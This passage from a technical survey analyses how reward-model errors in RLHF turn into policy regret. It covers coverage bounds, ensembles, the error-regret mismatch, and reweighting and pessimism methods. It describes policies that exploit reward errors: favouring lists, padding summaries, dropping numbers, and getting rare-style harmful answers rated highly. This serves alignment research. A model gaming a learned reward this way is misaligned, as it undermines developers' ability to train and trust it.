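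The bound limits error only in directions that the comparisons cover. Suppose the features are accuracy and politeness, and the responses differ by one unit of accuracy in 99% of pairs and by one unit of politeness in the other 1%. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the weight on accuracy is off by at most $0.1/\sqrt{0.99}\approx0.1$, but the weight on politeness could be off by as much as $0.1/\sqrt{0.01}=1$. If no pair differed in politeness, its weight could take any value without changing the fit.

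Zhu and colleagues use this to construct an example where maximum likelihood fails no matter how much data is collected. The example has one prompt with four responses, and the true weights are $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ against B |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ against A, 1 against C |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 against B |
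| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Only the single comparison of B with C bears on the first weight. B wins it with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx27\%$. The fitted first weight is then positive, so A outscores D, and a policy that picks the top score loses 1.0 of true reward. For large $n$ the expected regret is therefore about 0.27, and adding more comparisons of A with B doesn't reduce it. (The theorem itself claims only a floor of 0.1.)

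Their remedy is pessimism. The developer takes the set of all weights that the bound allows, works out the lowest value each policy could have under any of them, and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. For a policy whose average feature vector is $\bar\phi_\pi$, that lowest value is

$$\underline V(\pi)=\bar\phi_\pi^\top\hat\theta-f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $f$ is the right side of the first bound. The penalty is large for features that the comparisons rarely varied. In the example, the true weights lie in the allowed set with high probability, so the lowest value of A cannot exceed −0.9 and that of B cannot exceed −1. C scores zero under any weights, so the pessimistic policy avoids both A and B. D appears in no comparison, but its features equal the difference between those of A and B, so the many comparisons of A with B measure its reward well.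 Once $n$ is large enough for D's lowest value to rise above zero, the policy picks it.

The general proof adds and subtracts pessimistic values:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\underline V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\underline V(\pi^*)-\underline V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\underline V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\underline V$. The last cannot be positive if $\underline V$ is a lower bound. That leaves only the uncertainty about the best policy, which is at most $2f\,\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$. A developer who uses pessimism therefore needs comparisons that cover the best policy's responses, while one who trusts the fitted scores also needs enough data on bad responses to rule them out. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

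The allowed set is hard to compute for a full neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF serves as a substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses like those in the data. It is a rough substitute because it penalizes every departure from the reference policy, including those whose reward the comparisons measure well.

### Bounds for neural networks

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* replaces the linear assumption with a weaker one, that the true reward is a smooth function of its inputs. The reward model is a feed-forward network of width $W$ and depth $D$. In place of the exact split of excess risk, the analysis uses an upper bound:

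$$R(\hat r)-R(r^*)\;\le\;\underbrace{2\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}\big|R(r)-\hat R_n(r)\big|}_{\text{stochastic error}}+\underbrace{\inf_{r\in\mathcal F}\big[R(r)-R(r^*)\big]}_{\text{approximation error}} .$$

The stochastic error is twice the largest gap between training loss $\hat R_n$ and expected loss $R$ for any function in the class. Its bound grows like $WD/\sqrt n$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on the approximation error shrinks like $(WD)^{-2\beta/d}$, where $d$ is now the number of inputs and $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the true reward. Setting the two bounds equal gives the best $WD$ for a given amount of data and an error bound of order $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$. With 10 inputs and $\beta=2$, the exponent is $-1/7$, so halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons.

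Clear preferences make the best response easier to identify, which tightens the bound on regret for a given error in the scores. The margin condition limits how often the best response is nearly tied with another: the share of prompts on which it wins with probability below $\tfrac12+t$ is at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer near-ties. The regret of a policy that picks the response with the top score is then at most a constant times $\big(\|\hat r-r^*\|^2\big)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$. Ignoring the constant, a squared error of 0.01 gives a regret bound of 0.22 with no margin condition ($\alpha=0$), 0.1 at $\alpha=0.5$, and close to 0.01 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. However, wide reward gaps also make the exact scores harder to estimate, because the bound on the squared error contains a factor like Zhu and colleagues' $\gamma$, which gets worse as the gaps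 widen.

The paper tests the trade-off on synthetic data with 10 inputs, two possible actions and 16,384 training comparisons. The networks ranged from 64 parameters to about 20 million, with 50 repetitions for each size. Regret fell as the networks grew and then rose, but a wide range of sizes came close to the minimum, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact optimum. When the researchers made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons nearly random in a second test, regret rose and varied more from run to run. This result supports collecting clear labels, but it is weaker evidence for the margin condition itself, because near-random labels also make it harder to learn which action is better.

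Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers cannot compute the existing bounds. Some require a measure of the complexity of the reward-function class, which is unknown for a large network. Others depend on the true parameters or on a worst case over every possible reward function. Zhu and colleagues' extension to nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not shrink as $n$ grows, and they leave this problem unsolved.

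Chen and colleagues remove that term and then replace the true parameters in the bound with the learned ones. This requires them to assume that some setting of the network reproduces the true reward exactly and that the reward's first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters are bounded. The sample must also be sufficiently large, the parameter space sufficiently small, and the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, now computed from gradients of the reward instead of features, must be positive. That eigenvalue measures how well the comparisons cover the direction they cover least, and it was 0.01 in the politeness example. They acknowledge that the bound gives no guarantee if the eigenvalue is zero.

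For a modern reward model, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is zero. The matrix is a sum of $n$ terms, one per comparison, and each term covers one direction, so a model with more parameters than comparisons has some directions with no coverage. A modern model might have 8 billion trainable parameters and only 100,000 comparisons. Chen and colleagues tested a network with 84 parameters, which scored the movements of a simulated running robot.

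Bounds that count parameters are also too loose to be useful at this scale. For a feed-forward network with 32 layers of width 4,096 and 100,000 comparisons, $WD/\sqrt n$ is about 410, while giving each response a probability of one half yields a log loss of only 0.69 per comparison. The bound is true but uninformative about a network that performs well on held-out data. In some experiments, test error falls again once a network is large enough to fit every training example, a pattern called double descent.

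The definition of estimation error also becomes unclear. It refers to the exact minimiser of the training loss, but the Bradley–Terry loss has no minimiser when a network can fit every label, because widening the score gaps always lowers the loss further. Many different networks can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The one a developer gets depends on the pretrained starting point, the order of the data and when training stops, so the line between estimation and optimisation error depends on the training procedure as well as the data.

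### Measuring the error by retraining

Developers can instead estimate these errors by training again. The simplest tool is a learning curve, a plot of held-out loss against the number of comparisons. Suppose the loss is 0.63 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.58 with 40,000. If estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the curve levels off at 0.53, so unlimited data would lower the loss by another 0.05. If it shrinks like $1/n$, the curve levels off at 0.563, and unlimited data would lower the loss by only 0.017. A third run with 20,000 comparisons could in principle show which rate is right, but the predicted losses are 0.601 and 0.597, and chance variation between runs could easily hide a difference that small. The loss at which the curve levels off also combines irreducible and approximation error, which a single curve can't separate. A reward model's curve may not predict how much data DPO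 would need, because DPO fits a different function.

A curve also depends on which comparisons the developer adds. Chen and colleagues trained their 84-parameter network on 100 comparisons and reached 73.4% accuracy. Adding 50 randomly chosen trajectories raised accuracy to 77.4%, while adding 50 selected to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4%. This 19-point gap is large, although they report no spread over repeated runs and the small network suits their method.

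Bootstrapping estimates how much the scores depend on the particular sample. The developer draws $n$ comparisons with replacement from the $n$ in the dataset, trains a model on them, and repeats. Each resample contains about 63% of the original comparisons, some several times. If the dataset includes many comparisons for each prompt or annotator, resampling whole prompts or annotators is safer, because comparisons that share a prompt or annotator are not independent.

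Retraining with a new random seed keeps the data fixed and changes only such things as the initial weights of the new layers and the order of the examples. For the score of a given response, the two sources of spread add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{data}}\big(\mathbb E_{\text{seed}}[\hat r]\big)}_{\text{which comparisons}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{seed}}(\hat r)\big]}_{\text{which run}} .$$

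Retraining with new seeds measures only the second term, but that term can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model fine-tuning, repeated one training recipe with different seeds. The results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests, because that bar accounts only for the limited number of test questions. A developer who compares two recipes with one run each may therefore mistake random variation between seeds for an improvement.

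Raw scores can exaggerate how much reward models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on the same data over one frozen Gemma-2B model and found that their scores for the same response had a variance between 3 and 14. But some of this variance may come only from the arbitrary constant that each head can add to all its scores on a prompt. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that such offsets can inflate the measured uncertainty. The developer can avoid this by comparing the heads on the difference between two responses' scores, or by adding a training penalty that pulls the average score towards zero.

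### Ensembles and the errors they share

If a reward model's score depends partly on chance, averaging the scores of several models should reduce the error, and large differences between their scores should reveal responses that the preference data cover poorly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested both ideas in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The versions differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and which part of the pretraining text they read. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data with new seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

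The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 points). Their differences appeared when one model picked the best of many responses and the others scored its choice.

| 3-billion-parameter models | Same model | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seed |
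|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: score of the best of 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Summaries: same top choice | – | 43% | 26% |
| Helpfulness: score of the best of 32 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |
| Helpfulness: same top choice | – | 47% | 35% |

For summaries, a reward model scored the summary it ranked highest 0.53 above the score given by models with a different pretraining seed. The gap was only 0.25 when the other models shared its pretraining seed, so a developer who varies only the fine-tuning seed would miss more than half of the inflation found in these experiments. The full inflation may be larger, because the models with different pretraining seeds learned from the same preference data.

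Eisenstein and colleagues next combined five models into an ensemble and used its score to choose responses. They used a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the chosen response beat one from the original policy.

| Reward used to choose | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five, new fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
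| Mean of five, new pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

They also tried scores that penalise disagreement, such as the mean minus the standard deviation or the lowest of the five. These did slightly better for summaries with smaller models, but the plain mean did best at the largest size. So most of the gain came from averaging out individual errors, and little came from penalising disagreement. This is only weak support for pessimism, although the standard deviation over five similar networks is a much cruder measure of uncertainty than the one in the linear theory.

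Ensembles still helped under reinforcement learning, which moves a policy further from its starting point than picking from samples does, but they could fail. With the smallest reward models, loosening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 on the summary task lowered the judge's score from −0.46 to −1.78 for single models, and from −0.32 to −0.87 for ensembles that took the median across models with different pretraining seeds.

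Shared error explains the limit. Treat each member's error on a response as the sum of a part common to all members and a part of its own, both averaging zero over some fixed set of responses. If the common part has variance 0.6 and each member's own part has variance 0.4, the error of the average of $K$ members has variance

$$0.6+\frac{0.4}{K}.$$

One member has an error variance of 1.0, and the average of five has a variance of 0.68. Averaging a hundred members would only reduce it to 0.604, because 0.6 of the variance comes from error that all members share. Pretraining each member separately helps by making more of the error independent. If it changed the split to 0.4 shared and 0.6 independent, the average of five members would have a variance of 0.52.

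Disagreement among the ensemble's members reflects only the independent part of their errors. In the first case, the members' scores have an expected variance of 0.4, however large the common error is. A developer who assumed independent errors would calculate a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4/5}\approx0.28$ for the ensemble's average, but its typical error is $\sqrt{0.68}\approx0.82$. Once the developer has removed harmless offsets, strong disagreement shows that at least some members are wrong, but members can also agree because they have all made the same mistake.

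The arithmetic also holds only if the responses were not selected for their high scores. Training a policy against the ensemble favours responses on which the common error is positive, so the error no longer averages zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses ensembles through the covariance of their errors but does not treat covariance as a complete model of such optimisation.

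There is evidence that disagreement is a weak guide in practice. The same paper recounts that Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving trained bootstrap ensembles of language reward models in 2022 and used their disagreement to choose which comparisons to label next. This did no better than choosing at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error. Gleave and Irving blamed this partly on the ensemble members sharing a pretrained model. The contrast with Chen and colleagues' robot experiment suggests that targeted data collection depends on a good measure of what the data leave uncertain.

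Many newer methods reduce the compute that ensembles need by sharing more of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that put several output heads on one model, train a small set of additional weights for each member, or average the members' parameters into a single network. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) takes its uncertainty signal from three bootstrap-trained models, and a standard deviation estimated from three values is typically off by about half. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and derives one adjusted reward from it for training the policy. None of these methods reveals an error that every member shares, because a distribution built from the members' scores will be narrow wherever they all make the same error.

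Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors by reading the trained policies' outputs. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, and the same happened with three of the ensemble's five members. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. In each case, all the ensemble members rewarded the same pattern, even on outputs far from the preference data. In some cases, the policies' win rates fell more as they moved away from their starting point when the judge was PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, than when it was a T5 model trained on that data.

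## How reward error becomes policy regret when the outputs shift

A reward model's test error is measured on responses like those in the preference data, but the harm from its errors depends on the responses the policy ends up producing. Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness policy produced lists far more often than they appeared in the data, so a reward model that misjudged lists would have much lower error in testing than in use. The size of this gap depends partly on how far the policy has moved, and a simple bound expresses this relationship.

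### The coverage bound

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive the bound for a fixed policy $\pi$. Write $D_{\text{train}}$ for the distribution of prompts and responses behind the reward model's training data, and $D_\pi$ for the distribution that results when $\pi$ answers the prompts it meets in use. The reward model's error on one response is $e(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)$. Its average over the policy's own responses is the gap between the policy's value under the learned reward, $\hat V(\pi)$, and its true value:

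$$\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)=\mathbb E_{D_\pi}[e].$$

A KL penalty makes no difference here, because it appears in both values and cancels.

Reward-model training controls the error only under $D_{\text{train}}$, so the next step rewrites the average in terms of that distribution. Let $w=D_\pi/D_{\text{train}}$, the number of times more often the policy produces a response than the training data did. Multiplying each training probability by $w$ gives the policy's probability, so

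$$\mathbb E_{D_\pi}[e]=\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w\,e].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

$$\big|\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w\,e]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[e^2]}.$$

Since $w$ averages 1 under the training distribution, $\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w^2]-1$ is its variance, which is also the definition of the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence. This gives

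$$\big|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big|\;\le\;C(\pi)\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[e^2]},\qquad C(\pi)^2=1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\text{train}}).$$

The factor $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when the two distributions agree, and it is infinite if the policy produces a response that could never occur in the training data.

Suppose that one response has probability 0.01 in training, and that the reward model scores it 1 too high but gets every other response right. The mean squared error is 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is 0.1. If the policy always gives that response, $w$ is 100 there and 0 elsewhere, so $C^2=0.01\times100^2=100$ and $C=10$. The bound is $10\times0.1=1$, which equals the gap. The earlier example with 1,000 responses also attains the bound. Its $C$ is $\sqrt{1000}\approx31.6$ and its root-mean-square error is 0.035. Their product is 1.1, the amount by which the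 reward model overrated the chosen response.

The bound is exact in both examples because the only error is on the response that the policy came to favour. If the reward model had scored every response 0.1 too high, the training error would still be 0.01 and the bound would still be 1, but the gap would be only 0.1. Errors of opposite sign would shrink the gap further. So $C$ measures how much harm the shift allows, while the actual harm depends on whether the policy moves towards the errors, which it often does because training moves it towards high scores.

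A bound on regret follows by adding and subtracting learned values. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned value, it can beat the best policy $\pi^*$ only because the reward model underrates $\pi^*$, overrates $\hat\pi$, or both. Therefore

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big(C(\pi^*)+C(\hat\pi)\big)\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[e^2]}.$$

Pessimism removes the dependence on $C(\hat\pi)$, so the data need to cover only the best policy.

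For language models, $C$ can be very large. If the prompts are the same in training and in use, $C^2$ is at least $e^{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy, which generated the training responses. A divergence of 20 makes $C$ at least $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the value gap is then uninformative unless the root-mean-square error is below about 0.00005. $C$ can be large even when the divergence is small. Suppose a policy follows the reference policy 99% of the time and, the other 1% of the time, gives one particular response that has probability $10^{-8}$ under the reference policy. Its KL divergence is only 0.13, but its $C$ is about 100.

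The developer also can't measure $\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[e^2]$, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, because it compares the learned reward with the true one and annotators supply only choices. The formula is more useful for showing what to reduce than for certifying a particular policy. (Their full theorem adds errors from sampling and from clipping the KL penalty, which arise during policy training.)

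### Separating new prompts from new responses

The distributions can differ because users ask different questions or because the policy answers the same questions differently. Let $\rho_{\text{label}}$ be the distribution of prompts in the preference data and $\rho$ the distribution in use, and suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote the responses that annotators compared. The density ratio then splits into a product:

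$$w(x,y)=\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Squaring it, averaging over responses, and replacing each prompt's average by the largest one gives $C(\pi)\le C_{\text{prompt}}\,C_{\text{policy}}$, where

$$C_{\text{prompt}}^2=\sum_x\frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)},\qquad C_{\text{policy}}^2=\max_x\,\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

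For example, medical questions might make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts in use, with the mix within each group unchanged. Then $C_{\text{prompt}}^2=0.5^2/0.1+0.5^2/0.9\approx2.78$, so $C_{\text{prompt}}\approx1.67$. If, for every prompt, the policy also always gives a response that previously had probability 0.01, $C_{\text{policy}}$ is 10 and the product is 16.7. Labelling more medical questions would reduce $C_{\text{prompt}}$ but not $C_{\text{policy}}$, which is the larger factor. To reduce $C_{\text{policy}}$, the developer needs labels on the new kind of response or a policy that changes less.

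Because $C_{\text{policy}}$ is computed at the worst prompt, the product can greatly overstate the shift. If the policy changed in this way on only one prompt in 1,000 and the prompts stayed the same, $C_{\text{policy}}$ would still be 10, but the true $C$ would be $\sqrt{0.001\times100+0.999}\approx1.05$.

### What low error guarantees

The coverage bound applies to a given policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues ask what a developer can guarantee before training the policy, knowing only the data distribution and the reward model's average error. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low error but its best policy has high regret.

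Lukas Fluri (2025) sets out the definition of a safe data distribution in a summary on the forum LessWrong. The definition uses a tolerated error $\epsilon$ and a tolerated regret $L$, with regret scaled so that the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1. A data distribution $D$ is safe if every reward model whose mean absolute error under $D$ is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's range leads to a policy with regret below $L$. The policy considered is one that is optimal for the learned reward, including any penalty.

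Low error does guarantee low regret if it is low enough. Provided that $D$ gives every possible output some probability, there is always an $\epsilon$ small enough to make it safe. For a single prompt and a single choice of response, the sufficient condition that Fluri and colleagues derive reduces to

$$\epsilon<\frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,\min_y D(y).$$

With 1,000 equally likely responses and a tolerated regret of 0.1, the error must stay below 0.00007. For a language model, the requirement is impossible to meet in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$. A better proof could relax the general condition by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$.

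In practice, a developer will settle for some fixed error $\epsilon$, such as 0.01, and many data distributions are then unsafe. If a policy has regret of at least $L$ and its outputs together have probability below $\epsilon$ in the data, a reward model can give those outputs the top score and match the true reward everywhere else. Its average error stays below $\epsilon$, yet the bad policy is optimal under it. The summary's example is harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. These are so rare in training data that a reward model could rate them highly without noticeably increasing its error, even if it correctly penalised ordinary harmful answers.

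Choosing the data more carefully may not be enough. Suppose a chatbot could give harmful answers in 100 styles that do not overlap, such as 100 languages. Under any data distribution, the probabilities of these styles add to at most 1, so at least one style has a probability of 0.01 or less. More generally, if there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies with no outputs in common, every data distribution is unsafe at error $\epsilon$. For small problems without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues can compute exactly which distributions are safe, but the calculation requires the true reward, which the developer is trying to learn.

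### What a penalty repairs

Similar results hold when training penalises departures from a reference policy. If the data cover every output, a small enough error guarantees that the penalised policy has lower regret than the reference policy, provided that the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalised true reward. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, a data distribution is still unsafe if it makes the outputs of a worst policy rare enough, although they must be rarer than they would without the penalty.

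Fluri and colleagues prove a separate version for RLHF, with a reward model fitted to comparisons of the reference policy's responses and a KL penalty. If every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, the data are unsafe, whichever prompts the developer chooses. This happens because the optimal penalised policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose that all ordinary responses have a true reward of 1 and the reward model scores them correctly, while one bad response has a true reward of 0 and a reference probability of one in a million. With $\beta=0.05$, a mistaken score of 1.92 makes the policy give the bad response 99% of the time, but adds less than 0.000002 to the mean absolute error. As the bad response becomes rarer, the score needed to overcome the penalty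 grows only logarithmically, while the mistake's weight in the average error falls in proportion to the response's reference probability.

Restricting the learned scores to a range of 1 would prevent this example. The penalty would then provably stop any response from becoming more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before, so on unchanged prompts $C$ would be at most $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. At $\beta=0.05$ this limit is about 22,000, which is too large to be useful. At $\beta=1$ it is 1.65, but the policy can barely change, so a developer gets a useful guarantee only by giving up most of the optimisation.

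### Worst cases and typical cases

"Worst case" here means that a single bad reward model is enough to make a data distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri writes that deep learning often does better than its worst case and that reward learning should too. He leaves open how many failures in practice come from the mechanism in the theorems. He offers the theorems as a possible explanation for jailbreaks and calls them weak evidence that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use. He also suggests that the RLHF theorem deals with the objection that the analysis ignores how particular algorithms learn. It does so only partly, because it includes the preference loss and the KL penalty but still allows any reward model with a low loss, including ones a neural network would be very unlikely to learn.

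Typical cases can be better because a reward model doesn't learn each response's score separately. A network that penalises harmful answers in English may also penalise them in Finnish. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a coverage coefficient that reflects this. Let $\Delta_r$ be the difference in reward $r$ between two responses. Their coefficient, which they set to zero if the expression is negative, is

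$$C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)=\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi,\,\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r)^2\big]}}.$$

The numerator compares a response from $\pi$ with one from a baseline policy, and the denominator averages over the pairs that annotators compared. Both use differences, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels. The supremum is over reward models in the class $\mathcal R$ instead of all functions, so shared structure can keep the coefficient small even when individual responses are rare.

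In the earlier example, where only 1% of pairs differed in politeness and the rest in accuracy, $C_{\mathcal R}$ is about 1 for a policy one unit more accurate than the baseline and 10 for a policy one unit more polite. Neither value depends on whether the policy's exact sentences appeared in the data. A policy that picks Zhu and colleagues' response D likewise has a finite $C_{\mathcal R}$, even though its $C$ is infinite when measured by the density ratio.

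With a flexible network the protection is uncertain, because the class also contains functions that treat the rare responses differently. Only experiments can show how often training produces such functions. The lists and copied passages in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments show that ordinary training does produce some harmful errors, but those errors were broad preferences that carried over too far, not isolated high scores like the one in the proofs.

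### New labels and reweighted old ones

The most direct way to reduce the coverage coefficient is to label some of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. If a share $c$ of the new training distribution comes from the current policy on the prompts it receives in use, no density ratio can exceed $1/c$, so $C$ is at most $1/\sqrt c$. A share of one tenth therefore keeps $C$ below 3.2. In the earlier example, the share of the response with probability 0.01 would rise to about 0.11. An error of 1 on that response would then contribute 0.11 to the mean squared error instead of 0.01, so training would be more likely to correct it. This bound holds only until the policy changes again, and each round of retraining needs new labels.

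Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to avoid that cost by reusing the old labels. They observe that when a reward model cannot represent what people want, its best fit to the reference policy's responses is generally not its best fit to the current policy's, even with unlimited data. Suppose people like answers of about 300 words, with a true reward of $-(z-3)^2$ for a length of $z$ hundred words, but the reward model can only be linear in length. Comparisons of 100-word with 200-word answers give it a slope of +3 per hundred words, while comparisons of 400-word with 500-word answers give it a slope of −3. A policy trained on the first model will keep lengthening its answers well past the ideal. If the model class contained the true reward, unlimited data would remove the problem, because a language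 model gives every response some probability.

The correction, called importance weighting, multiplies each comparison's loss by the ratio of its probability under the current policy $\pi$ to its probability under the policy that generated it:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The weighted average then estimates the loss on pairs from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues prove that if the weights never exceed some $W$, the excess loss of the fitted model shrinks to zero as the data grow. Their bound is proportional to $W$, which can be very large because each weight multiplies the ratios for two responses. Suppose a kind of response made up 1% of the training responses and the policy now produces nothing else. Both responses are of that kind in only one training pair in 10,000. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons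 contains about ten such pairs, each with a weight of 10,000, and the fit depends entirely on them.

The method alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward model with new weights. At each stage, it also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy, since the refitted model should be most accurate near that policy. In a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a reward model of only four hidden units, standard PPO first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Three stages with the correction brought the policy close to the optimum.

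The language-model experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model both to label 278,496 pairs of responses and to evaluate the results. The table gives the share of the final policy's responses that this model rated above the reference responses in each dataset.

| Task and starting model | Before RLHF | DPO | PPO | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
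| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The 6.9-billion-parameter model used GRPO, a related method, instead of PPO. The corrected method beat PPO or GRPO in every row, and on summaries it did so after two stages with a third fewer training samples. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the corrected method reached a win rate of 70.4% after three stages, compared with 57.0% for PPO. Another approach adds machine-generated labels on the current policy's responses. In Ackermann and colleagues' own implementation, it reached only 57.1% on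 summaries with Pythia 1B, below PPO in the same setting.

It is much less clear that reweighting produced the gains. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in the language-model experiments. A pair that the current policy is 10,000 times more likely to produce then counts for about 1% more than an ordinary pair, before a further smoothing step. In their ablation on summaries, most of the gain came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty, with no change to the reward model. This raised the win rate from 59.6% for plain PPO to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three.

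These results come from single runs, and in the main experiment the same methods had a standard deviation of two to three points across seeds. A gain of 1.1 points from reweighting is therefore indistinguishable from noise, and a gain of 4.2 points is suggestive at best. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no trend to suggest that a stronger correction helps. Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening PPO's penalty alone could not match their method. The toy problem, where they used the full weights, supports the theory better than the language-model results do. Those results are better evidence for moving the penalty's reference point in stages.

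### Training against an adversarial reward

Reweighting changes which responses the reward model fits best. Liu, Lu and colleagues instead make the policy robust to reward models that the data don't rule out. For each candidate policy, an adversary picks the reward function that minimises the sum of the policy's advantage over a baseline policy and the loss on the comparisons. The developer then chooses the policy that does best against its adversary, after subtracting a KL penalty. The adversary can lower the reward of responses that the data hardly cover without increasing the loss much, which it can't do for well-covered responses. This is a form of pessimism that penalises reward functions for fitting the comparisons poorly instead of restricting them to a fixed set.

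Their theorem bounds how far the resulting policy's true reward can fall below that of any other policy $\pi$. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with $C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)^2$, so the data need to cover only the policy the developer hopes to match. It also contains a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 70 for $R=2$ and 160,000 for $R=6$. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true reward, which rules out the problem Ackermann and colleagues set out to correct.

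Under further conditions on the reward class, which linear rewards satisfy but neural networks may not, the method reduces to adding a term to the DPO loss that encourages the policy to imitate the baseline. The experiments use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. For example, suppose responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers $a$ to $b$. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of $a$ and $b$, so it is smallest when $b$ has probability zero. The split between $a$ and $c$ doesn't affect it, so a policy that gives $c$ half the time also minimizes the loss. With the imitation term, the loss is smallest only when the policy always gives $a$.

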